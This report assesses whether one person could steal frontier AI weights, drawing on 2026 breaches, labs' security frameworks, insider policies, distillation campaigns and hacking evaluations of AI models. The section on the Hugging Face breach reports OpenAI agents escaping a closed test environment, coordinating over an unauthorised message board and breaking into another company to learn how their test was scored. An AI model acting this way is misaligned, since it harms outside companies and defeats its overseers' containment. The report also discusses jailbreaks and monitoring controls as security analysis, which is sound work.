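In August 2026 Australian police charged two men, aged 21 and 23, whom they accuse of belonging to TeamPCP. Police estimate that the whole campaign hit more than 1,000 organisations and stole over 500,000 credentials and at least 300 gigabytes of data, according to Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026). Neither man has been convicted, and investigators have not ruled out further arrests.

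Police and a security researcher disagree about what kind of group TeamPCP was. *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026) quotes a police statement that calls it a "highly organised syndicate" and reports that the police consider both of the charged men principal participants. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, said TeamPCP was hard to classify and "not especially sophisticated", and that it was dangerous because it quickly put other people's published techniques to use.

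If TeamPCP needed an organised team with separate roles, the attack belongs near RAND's OC3 class. If Eriksen is right, a capable individual might be able to carry out much of it alone, since the techniques were already public and the malware spread by itself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts rated attacks through suppliers' software as feasible even for amateurs, which is closer to Eriksen's view.

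However, an attack of this kind is a poor way to target one particular model. TeamPCP could not choose which developers would install the infected packages, and it collected an average of 500 credentials per organisation. A small group can't follow up half a million credentials before the victims start to cancel them. The police figure of 300 gigabytes, a minimum for the entire campaign, is less than a fifth of the size of one Kimi K3 file. TeamPCP collected small, valuable things from many victims, whereas stealing weights would have required it to stay in one victim's systems and move a very large file.

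### Three researchers inside OpenAI's code

In July 2026, three researchers from the security company Hacktron got into an internal OpenAI code repository as part of their security research. The Hacker News (2026) reports that they combined a flaw in the software behind OpenAI's public help forum with one in the company's login system to take over several employees' accounts, which gave them access to the repository. They used Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, to help them.

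The researchers went from their first look to internal access in less than 72 hours. They proposed a harmless code change to prove their access, then stopped and reported the flaws. According to Hacktron, OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours later and paid a $6,500 reward. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) adds that OpenAI cancelled the affected login sessions.

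Three people working for three days do at most nine days of work for one person. RAND's OC2 class describes a lone professional with several weeks, so the effort would fit within it. One person might lack a skill that a colleague had, but the case suggests that reaching a frontier lab's code doesn't always take a large group or many months.

The researchers had some advantages over a criminal. They could expect a reward rather than a prison sentence, so they had less reason to work slowly or hide what they did. A criminal would also have wanted to stay inside longer, giving a security team more time to notice. But the researchers stopped as soon as they had shown that the attack worked. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much further they would have got, and access to one repository doesn't show whether the login they had taken over could open anything close to the weights.

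At a lab that follows RAND's two-person rule for sensitive code, an intruder who can propose changes would still need to get them past the reviewers before the lab ran them.

### A supplier's files and a restricted model

In 2026 a group using the name Lapsus$ broke into Mercor, which recruits people to give feedback on AI models' answers and handles data from several AI companies. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the intruders allegedly took about four terabytes. They had chosen Mercor deliberately and got in through LiteLLM, a free software tool that another group, TeamPCP, had compromised earlier.

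Much of the stolen material was personal information about job candidates. Meta paused its contracts with Mercor after the breach, and other customers reconsidered theirs. There is no report that Mercor held any lab's weights, and a company that supplies human feedback would not normally need them. But it could know what a lab asks people to rate, and that may reveal something about how the lab trains its models after the initial training.

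The amount of data taken weakens the argument that a file's size protects it from theft. If the four-terabyte figure is correct, the intruders took more than twice the size of Kimi K3 from Mercor. Transferring that much data would take about nine hours over an unrestricted one-gigabit connection. However, Mercor is a supplier, not a frontier lab, and its servers may have had much weaker controls than a lab puts around its weights.

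A small group then gained access to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations because it was good at exploiting software flaws. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that a worker at an Anthropic contractor used their existing access to reach the model and shared it with colleagues. The group had worked out where to find Mythos partly from what the files stolen in the Mercor breach revealed about how Anthropic names things. The group reportedly used the model only for simple jobs such as making websites. The breach may also have exposed other Anthropic models.

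The worker was an insider without permission to use Mythos, and the colleagues were outsiders who got in through the worker. A lab that assesses insider risk only among its own employees would miss someone like the worker.

These users could ask Mythos questions, but the weights stayed on the servers, so Anthropic could still cut off their access. For some purposes, though, access is nearly as useful as a copy. Someone who wanted help with one cyberattack might need the model for only a few days, and would then have no reason to try to steal its weights, which is much harder.

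### Exposures that needed no attacker

Labs have also published their own material by mistake. Value The Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* reports that Anthropic exposed nearly 2,000 source code files, containing more than 500,000 lines, for about three hours. A database that anyone could open had earlier exposed details of Mythos.

At forty characters a line, half a million lines come to 20 megabytes, which anyone who found them could download in under three minutes, even at one megabit a second. Three hours, though a short time for the company to notice its mistake, is therefore ample time for someone to copy the code, and a single copy is enough to make the exposure permanent. The number of lines doesn't measure the code's value, because a rival might learn less from half a million lines of a customer product than from one page about a new training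 method.

OpenAI had a similar accident. According to Value The Markets, some paying users of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, saw a menu meant for staff, which let them choose GPT-5.5 and other models the company had not yet released. Some developers tried GPT-5.5 before the menu disappeared. The accident did not expose any weights.

A lone outsider can benefit from such mistakes without any skill, but can't count on them. Someone who wants a specific lab's training code might check for years and find only marketing pages. The accidents also involved code and access, which a lab has to move around and connect to the internet in its normal work. A weights file of more than a terabyte is harder to publish by accident.

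### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation gives a company some of a model's abilities without the weights. The company sends the model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The method is common and often lawful, and labs use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about companies that use it on a competitor's model against the competitor's terms of service.

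In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of creating more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and exchanging over 16 million messages with Claude. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives. OpenAI said Chinese firms got round its access restrictions by sending requests through other companies' services.

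Anthropic's later figures are much higher. It said in September that it had stopped campaigns by seven Chinese labs and had counted more than 151 million such exchanges from over 3,500 accounts between May and July 2026. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *KI-Firma Anthropic* reports that Anthropic attributed the largest campaign to people associated with the Chinese technology group Alibaba. The counts are Anthropic's own, and it competes with the companies it accuses. Computer Weekly also notes that US developers are accused of training on other people's data without permission.

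If the figures are roughly right, this was the work of organisations. The accounts averaged about 43,000 exchanges each over the three months, or one every three minutes, day and night. One person could write a program to send the questions, but it would be harder to open and replace thousands of accounts, pay for the answers, and train a model on them. If an exchange cost one cent, which is a low guess for long answers from an expensive model, 151 million exchanges would cost about $1.5 million. RAND's lone professional could pay for one million exchanges, less than 1% of the total, leaving no money for training.

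A person could do something similar on a small scale by collecting several thousand answers on one subject and using them to tune a model that is free to download. The tuned model might copy a narrow skill or a writing style, but it would not reproduce Claude as a whole. One person could still benefit from a large campaign if a company trained a model on the answers and released it publicly.

Distillation also gives the lab more time to respond than the theft of weights does. The attacker has to keep querying the model, so the lab has months to spot the pattern and close the accounts. The attacker keeps the answers already collected, but the copy stays incomplete, whereas someone who steals the weights has the whole model from the first day.

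### How far each intruder got

The 2023 breach of OpenAI's forum is the only intrusion in the table that the victim attributed to a single person. The Hacktron team and the group that used Mythos were small, while large organisations were behind the distillation campaigns and the attacks on Microsoft's email.

| Target | Who did it | Furthest point reached | Distance from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
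| Microsoft, email, 2023 and 2024 | Hackers based in China; Russian state hackers | Email, and in the Russian case some source code | No reported access to systems that hold models |
| Microsoft, code, 2022 | Lapsus$, a criminal group | Source code of ordinary products | Far, since the code was not for a frontier model |
| OpenAI, staff forum, 2023 | One private individual, in the executives' view | Discussions of how its technology works | Did not reach the systems that hold the models |
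| OpenAI, TanStack attack, May 2026 | TeamPCP, a group | Two employee devices and credentials from some code repositories | No evidence of access, according to OpenAI |
| Mistral, May 2026 | TeamPCP | Allegedly 450 code repositories | Outside the core code and research systems, according to Mistral |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Three Hacktron researchers | One internal code repository | Unknown, because they stopped there |
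| Mercor, 2026 | A group that used the name Lapsus$ | Allegedly four terabytes of a supplier's data | Outside the labs' own networks |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos, 2026 | A small group with a contractor's access | Use of the restricted model | Could use the model but did not have the file |
| Anthropic, distillation, 2026 | Seven Chinese labs, according to Anthropic | More than 151 million exchanges with Claude | Copied behaviour without access to the file |

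## Whether the labs' defences would stop one person

No evidence has emerged that any of the intruders of 2026 reached a frontier model's weights, and good defences may be one reason. Outsiders know those defences mainly from the labs' safety frameworks, in which each lab explains which dangerous abilities it tests its models for and how it will protect a model that has them. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, twelve developers have published a framework, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind.

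These frameworks focus on catastrophic harm, so labs that follow them protect a model's weights according to the harm a thief could do with them. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon gets more protection than one that is merely valuable to competitors. Source code and research ideas get much less attention. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, for example, lists model weights, training data and customer data among its critical assets, but not source code or research methods.

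### Which attackers the labs plan for

Anthropic calls its current protections AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It brought them into force in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). Despite the similar name, ASL-3 is on a separate scale from RAND's SL3, and Anthropic does not say where its present security falls on RAND's scale. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals updated in October 2026, Anthropic says it wants its models to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It adds that it can't assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

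Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a more precise aim for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The developer of such a model should be able to make a strong case that stealing the weights would not make individuals or fairly small teams much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard continuously but does not guarantee it. The standard covers lone attackers, but it concerns catastrophes rather than theft itself. A company would not fail it if an engineer sold a model to a competitor that kept it safe.

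Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses RAND's levels. It recommends "Security Level 2+" for models that could greatly help with weapons, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation. This level is RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and against well-funded attackers who don't work for a state. The framework recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI development, and SL4 for one that could do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at about the same cost.

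These are the minimum levels Google thinks the whole industry should apply. Google says its own security "may commonly exceed" the recommendations, but does not state what level its weights have reached. It also adopts RAND's goals for each level without the concrete benchmarks, such as deadlines for security updates, so two labs could both claim level 2+ and have quite different controls.

Google stops at 2+ for weapons on the grounds that the people who would gain most from a model's help have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be as capable as RAND's OC3 attackers. That is reasonable if the thief and the weapon maker are the same person, but a capable hacker or an employee could steal the model and publish it, and then anyone could use it, as with the leaked LLaMA.

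OpenAI does not specify a class of attacker or a RAND level in its framework. It says it implements "appropriate" security to protect critical assets from unauthorised access, but nobody can judge whether the measures are appropriate without knowing which attackers they are meant to stop.

Meta and xAI gave shorter accounts in their 2025 frameworks. Meta said it would give only a small number of experts access to its riskiest models and protect those models against hacking as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. xAI said its security was sufficient to prevent a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. Such an actor could be a lone hacker or an employee acting alone. But xAI published this claim in August 2025, the month after one of its engineers allegedly copied its entire code base. xAI may not have meant the claim to cover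 code, and both companies may have revised their policies since.

### Employees who can reach the weights

In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the set of insiders the standard was meant to stop. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees under a government's control. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state was involved. Anthropic defined these as people who have lasting access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process model weights.

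The definition depends on access rather than skill. An engineer who knows little about hacking counts as sophisticated if they can ask for temporary access to the right machines. The standard therefore excludes the employees best placed to copy a model, but still applies to a lawyer or designer who would first have to break in.

Anthropic gave two reasons. The first is that the weapons scenarios behind ASL-3 involve large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which is more likely to happen through jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions) than through theft. The second is that the few employees who might be able to steal a model do not significantly affect the level of risk.

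The second reason is weak if the thief publishes the file, because a single employee could then give very many people a model without safeguards. Anthropic may still be right that jailbreaks are much more common, though a lab can usually fix a jailbreak, unlike a leak.

The standard excludes these employees, but other controls may still restrain them. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) still lists security controls that it planned in October 2024, many of which it said were already in place. Under that plan, anyone who wanted access to the weights would need a hardware key, a written reason and a colleague's approval, and the access would be temporary. Anthropic also planned a programme to encourage staff to report insider risks. The list was not binding, and because the standard excludes these employees, Anthropic does not promise that such controls would stop a determined employee with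 access.

The current policy gives such employees more attention, but only for future models. It recommends that once AI can automate AI research, a lab should be able to restrain malicious staff with the highest level of access, including its chief executive. Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly reach that point as early as the beginning of 2027. But the recommendation is for the whole industry, and the company says it can't commit to doing this alone.

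Google treats insiders more broadly. It suggests that measures for level 2+ "may include" a dedicated insider risk team, and background and identity checks for staff with sensitive access. It also says its existing controls deal well enough with employees who might misuse a dangerous model, but misuse is a different risk from theft.

### Controls the labs describe

The three most detailed accounts, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, concentrate on different things.

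| Lab | Controls around the weights | Measures for staff | Checks by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fewer accounts with standing access; a default block on traffic leaving its computing clusters | AI analysis of central records to spot worrying behaviour (due January 2027) | Outside review of its risk reports in some circumstances; roughly annual review of its procedures |
| OpenAI | Encryption, approval by several people, detailed logs and limits on the rate of access | Screening, training and monitoring for unusual activity | Security audits and certification; internal and external assessments, including attempted intrusions |
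| Google | Access management and hardened interfaces to unreleased weights | Examples for level 2+, such as background checks | Penetration tests and other assessments; outside parties where Google thinks them appropriate |

OpenAI's list is the most useful for judging a lone attacker because it includes approval by several people as a current control. RAND's SL3 also requires this, along with many other controls, so this one alone isn't enough to put OpenAI at SL3.

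Anthropic gave the fullest account of recent work in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026). Most of the work began in early April, after the company concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its Mythos model had become an attractive target for well-resourced attackers, and staff were using many more autonomous AI agents. Anthropic reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, paused most new product features, and let each team return to its old work only after meeting strict criteria. Most teams had done so by early summer.

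Two of the changes directly affect theft by one person. Fewer accounts now have standing access to systems that hold weights, so a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen login is less likely to be able to reach them directly. The computing clusters also block outgoing traffic unless someone has allowed it, which makes it harder to move a very large file out. Anthropic has not published how many accounts had standing access before or after the change, or how many exceptions to the block remain.

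Anthropic says it needed such a large effort eleven months after activating ASL-3 because the threat had grown. Another possible reason is that the protections had been weaker than the 2025 announcement suggested, since some of the work consisted of retiring old configurations and shared services.

By July 2027, Anthropic aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements whose details it keeps private. It also says that security depends on the weakest link. For example, if a lab has 20 independent weaknesses and each gives a particular attacker a 5% chance of getting in, the attacker's overall chance is 64%. Fixing 16 of them reduces it to 19%, but the remaining four still matter to a lab that faces many attackers.

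Anthropic has tested what it would take to run its main work on networks cut off from the internet. In May 2026 it doubted that this was feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments soon. It had done less on the physical security those environments would need.

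Google's restrictions affect ordinary staff more visibly. In early 2026, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Mint reported that Google has rooms for its most sensitive engineering work where it forbids outside phones and computers. In the summer of 2025, Google told employees it was restricting their use of other companies' applications and AI systems. Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, said open working environments would become more constrained.

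The article appeared after prosecutors charged a former Google hardware engineer with stealing secrets about its Pixel phones. In a separate case, an engineer in India photographed details of an unreleased phone chip on his screen and later posted some of the company's material online. Banning phones from a room guards against theft by photograph, which a limit on file transfers can't detect. The ban therefore mainly protects designs and ideas.

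OpenAI also tightened its controls in the summer of 2026, after one of its unreleased models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports stricter limits on network access and permissions across OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI added these limits to contain its own models, but a person trying to take files out would face many of the same limits.

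### From a promise to a test

A lab may promise that all its weights are encrypted and still have an old, unencrypted copy on a forgotten server. Someone has to look for such copies to check whether the lab has kept its promise, and a skilled team has to try to obtain a readable file to find out whether encryption would stop a thief. The published frameworks contain mostly promises and descriptions of controls, with very few results from attempts to defeat them.

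A safeguard that a lab has promised can be missing in practice. Anthropic introduced models with bioweapons filters in May 2025, but the filters did not run on conversations with contractors until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed the lapse in a risk report in August. No weights were lost, and the filters protect against misuse, not theft. But the gap lasted eleven months at a company that publishes more about its safeguards than most, and outsiders could not have found it from the policy.

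Misconfiguration caused another failure at Anthropic. In incidents it reported in July 2026, its models reached real computer systems from a test environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The outside company that ran the environment had left the connection open by mistake. Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute to the incidents, and nobody stole anything from it. But it admits it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the environment's configuration, when it needed several. A lab that relied on one layer to isolate its weights would run the same risk.

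Audits can catch some failures of this kind, such as former employees still having working accounts. OpenAI has SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an independent auditor checks whether a company's stated controls worked over a period of months. It also holds ISO 27001 certification, which shows that a company has an organised system for managing security risks. But these audits are designed for companies of all kinds, and passing one does not show that a company could stop a skilled attacker from stealing a model.

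Red teaming comes closer to answering that question. A red team attacks a company with its permission, using methods a real attacker might use. OpenAI and Google both describe such tests, though neither gives results in its framework. How much it means when a red team finds nothing depends on how good the team is. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a lab has a gap that one professional could exploit. If a team that would find such a gap 70% of the time finds nothing, the chance that the gap exists falls to 23%. If the team would find it only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to 44%. A lab that reports passing a test, without saying who attacked it and for how long, therefore tells outsiders little.

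The field has no agreed standard for such a test. Gekker and colleagues consulted industry and government leaders, who ranked specifications for top-tier red teaming as the second most cost-effective priority in AI security and methods for auditing AI companies as the seventh most important. Gekker and two co-authors work for Irregular, which sells red teaming and auditing to frontier labs. They disclosed this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to check whether it had influenced the recommendations.

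Anthropic has shown that a lab can publish a meaningful test without giving attackers instructions. In October 2026 it compared an automated red-teaming system with people who had tried to get past its bioweapons filters for a reward. The system matched or beat the best human attempt on all eight questions against all three generations of filters, and it took one or two days where the human contest took weeks or months. The comparison covered only jailbreaks, so it doesn't show how hard the weights are to steal. A similar summary of attempts to steal a decoy weights file would be much more informative about lone attackers.

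The closest thing to a published outside test of OpenAI's defences is the Hacktron researchers' intrusion in July 2026, two months after OpenAI released its framework. The intrusion revealed a failure in how OpenAI protected code, but it did not test the approvals, logs and limits around the weights.

Independent grades of AI companies' safety cover much more than theft. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with AI risk, gave no company an overall grade above C+ in its 2025 AI Safety Indexes. Its reviewers relied largely on public documents and companies' answers to questions, and did not try to break in. Readers can use the grades to compare what labs disclose and promise, but not to judge how well the labs' defences work.

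### Good practice or weak promises

The labs can fairly argue that their security matches or exceeds normal industry practice. OpenAI has the certifications that large customers expect. Google protects its models with its company-wide security infrastructure and adds measures designed for AI. Few companies reassign 150 engineers to security and related work or require several people to approve access to a file.

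The labs also have reasons to avoid stricter promises. Anthropic argues that if one careful lab stopped to build much stronger protection while others continued, the labs with the weakest protection would set the pace. Google similarly says its recommended security levels do little for society unless the whole field adopts them. Both prefer to judge measures by their purpose, because a fixed list of controls soon goes out of date. Describing every control in detail would also help attackers.

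These arguments are strongest for defences against states, which are very expensive. They are weaker for measures against one person, because a lab benefits from those whatever its competitors do.

Google also told the Journal that its controls had allowed it to catch thieves and bring them to justice. That is true of Linwei Ding. The authorities charged him before he could take a planned flight to China, but long after his first upload.

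Critics find the pledges uneven and hard to verify. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, praises Google for raising its security recommendation from SL2 to SL2+ in April 2026 and for paying more attention to insiders. The reviewer objects that the framework still relies on Google's judgement, with limited outside accountability, and doesn't explain who can block a release or what happens when staff disagree.

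One clause in Google's framework supports this objection. The clause lets Google accept less security than it recommends if Google judges the protection adequate, for example because it matches what other labs apply to similar models. If several labs reasoned this way, each could cite the others as justification, and all could stay below the recommended level.

OpenAI's promises have been incomplete for the most dangerous models. In its *Preparedness Framework*, the company said it would require safeguards during development for any model that reached its "Critical" threshold. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical analysis of the April 2025 version, points out that OpenAI had not specified what those safeguards would be. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had early evidence that its Astra model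 might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was then rewriting the framework.

The sharpest dispute is about whether Anthropic loosened its policy in February 2026. The earlier policy committed it to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The new one separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, the policy recommends that the industry adopt security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, but commits Anthropic only to protections at least as strong as ASL-3. Anthropic still commits to delaying development in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead and can't show that it has contained the risk.

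This is a weaker promise, but it makes little difference to the risk from a lone outsider, since SL4 is meant to stop state operations. The May 2025 exclusion matters more for lone attackers, because the standard then stopped covering employees who can reach the weights.

In return, the new policy requires more disclosure. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months that covers its security measures and any important departures from them. Outside reviewers see almost the whole report, but Anthropic has to appoint them only when a model can automate AI research and the public version leaves out information that a reader would need. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can also ask for a review. A separate review, about once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, so the company could pass it and still have weak security.

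### What a lone outsider would face

If the controls work as the labs describe, a lone outsider is unlikely to take a frontier lab's weights. At OpenAI, an attacker with a stolen password would still need a second factor, as well as approval from several people to access the weights. At Anthropic, the attacker would also have to get a very large file out of a cluster that blocks outgoing traffic. These barriers work in different ways, so one employee's mistake should not defeat them all.

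This judgement deserves only moderate confidence because it rests on the labs' own descriptions of their defences and on the absence of a known theft. No published test has measured how often those defences fail. Meta's and xAI's 2025 policies give too little detail about controls to support a separate estimate for either company.

Code is more exposed, since most of the frameworks' detailed protections apply to weights. The Hacktron intrusion suggests that one capable outsider would have a realistic chance of reaching some of a lab's code, though not necessarily the part they wanted.

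### What a lone insider would face

An employee without access to the weights would face many of the same barriers as an outsider, but would know the company better and attract less suspicion at first. The labs' controls would probably stop most such employees from copying a whole model, mainly because they would need to make unusual requests or a very large transfer.

The labs offer much less assurance that they could stop an employee who already has access to the weights. Anthropic expressly says its standard doesn't cover such an employee. OpenAI and Google describe measures against insiders, but neither claims in its framework that these would stop someone with high-level access. The best barrier is a rule requiring other people to approve any copy, but the labs don't publish how carefully colleagues check requests or whether anyone can make an exception.

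An employee who tried to steal code or ideas would probably succeed in taking some. Google had security controls when Ding copied its files, and xAI had them when Li allegedly did the same. Those controls helped the companies identify a suspect afterwards, which is useful in court but does not undo the theft. Stricter physical security, narrower permissions and faster monitoring can reduce how much one person takes, but none of the labs promises to prevent an employee from leaving with what they have learned.

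## How AI tools change what one person can do

AI agents might close part of the gap between RAND's lone professional (OC2), who has up to $10,000 to spend, and the team of ten in the class above (OC3). An agent is a language model that can operate a computer and work through a long task without help, so it supplies labour and skills that one person may lack. For example, RAND's experts rated OC3 attackers well above a lone professional at finding and exploiting zero-days. If an agent can do that work, one skilled person may no longer need a team for it.

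No published test shows how far one person with an AI agent would get against a frontier lab. The closest evidence comes from tests on simulated company networks and from a real intrusion in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, builds simulated networks for models to attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", represents a company network of about 20 machines. Taking it over completely requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and works alone until it succeeds or uses up 100 million tokens. A run that used all 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026.

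AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the first complete takeovers, which Mythos Preview achieved in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and Opus 4.6 completed 16. A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded six times out of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

AISI warns that this network is an easier target than a real one. Nobody defends it, it lacks common security tools, and there is no penalty for setting off an alert. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them.

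The test also involves twenty hours of work, which is less than a team of ten could do. RAND's lone professional has several weeks, so a model that can finish the 32 steps would save that person time on work they could do without it. It would help an amateur much more.

Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated what Mythos Preview could do. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions one of their arguments, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of benchmarks. That is a reason to doubt that Mythos Preview was exceptional, but a second model with similar capabilities adds to the threat a lab faces.

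AISI then spent five months on a harder network, Zero Energy, with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The network simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The model has to gain administrator control of the research systems. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would manage this, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two models had done so.

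| Simulated network | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

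The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, RAND's lone professional could pay for about 60 runs.

Zero Energy is better evidence than the earlier test of whether one person can now replace a team. The models had to do original security research in several technical specialities and build some of their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests. Few people master all those specialities, which is one of the main reasons an attacker would need colleagues.

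Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways the test still differed from a real attack. AISI ran the models with their safeguards switched off. The network was small and had automated protection, but it had no security staff to respond, no real users, and none of the cloud services most companies rely on. A setup error also let the models start with more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though without any login. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as calling this "a position of assumed compromise", which an outsider would first have to reach.

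Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). But the NCSC thinks the simulated network is probably more secure than many real ones.

AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A bigger budget or a person guiding the model could improve them. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which is what matters most here.

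A thief who controlled a lab's research network would still have to find a readable copy of the weights and get it out unnoticed. AI has improved less at staying unnoticed than at breaking in. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that sells red teaming to frontier labs, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% for finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 52% for evasion, up from 51%. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This need not contradict AISI's findings, because the two testers may define "hardened" differently.

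### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills in an environment that should have been closed to the internet. OpenAI says the agents communicated through unauthorised channels, gained internet access and got into other companies' systems. At one of those companies, Hugging Face, the agents gained higher permissions and moved through internal systems.

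The agents targeted Hugging Face for information about the test, not for its secrets as such. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Investigators later concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

Those investigators were Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and they spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents, each meant to work alone, had used a shared message board between 7 and 13 July. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that they also found the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and about 700 agents had taken part in the attack.

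Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the attack involved tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, and that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. A person performing one action a minute for eight hours a day would need about seven working weeks to do 17,000. Many of the agents' actions were probably failed or repeated attempts that a skilled person would have skipped, so the attack probably saved less time than this comparison suggests.

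A lone outsider could not easily repeat this. The models ran with reduced safeguards, and the one that did most of the work was a research model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI also supplied the computing power. If each of the 700 agents had cost as much as a median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, the total would have been about $118,000. That is 12 times the budget of RAND's lone professional but well within the budget of a team of ten. The breach doesn't show whether a few agents would have succeeded more slowly.

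The difficulty of an attack also depends on the target. Hugging Face hosts models and datasets for the public, so its systems constantly have to accept files from strangers. A frontier lab does not need to give strangers any access to its weights.

The breach may be more informative about OpenAI's own defences. The agents started inside a frontier lab and reached the internet from an environment designed to prevent that. Someone stealing weights has to cross a similar boundary in the same direction, but with far more data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

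Hugging Face did better at detection, catching and containing the attack before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hundreds of agents working at once can do a great deal in a weekend, but they also produce a lot of activity that a security team can detect.

### Refusals and restricted access

The public can't use the strongest models in the way AISI did. In September, Fortune reported that OpenAI would limit the release of GPT-6 Astra because of its hacking ability. OpenAI says Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also says it applies stricter rules to accounts it considers risky.

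An attack that takes dozens of steps would be hard to run with a model that refuses most of them. But a single jailbreak may work on every request, so the refusal rate doesn't measure the share of attackers the safeguards stop. The Decoder reports that AISI found such a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 and that OpenAI then updated its safeguards.

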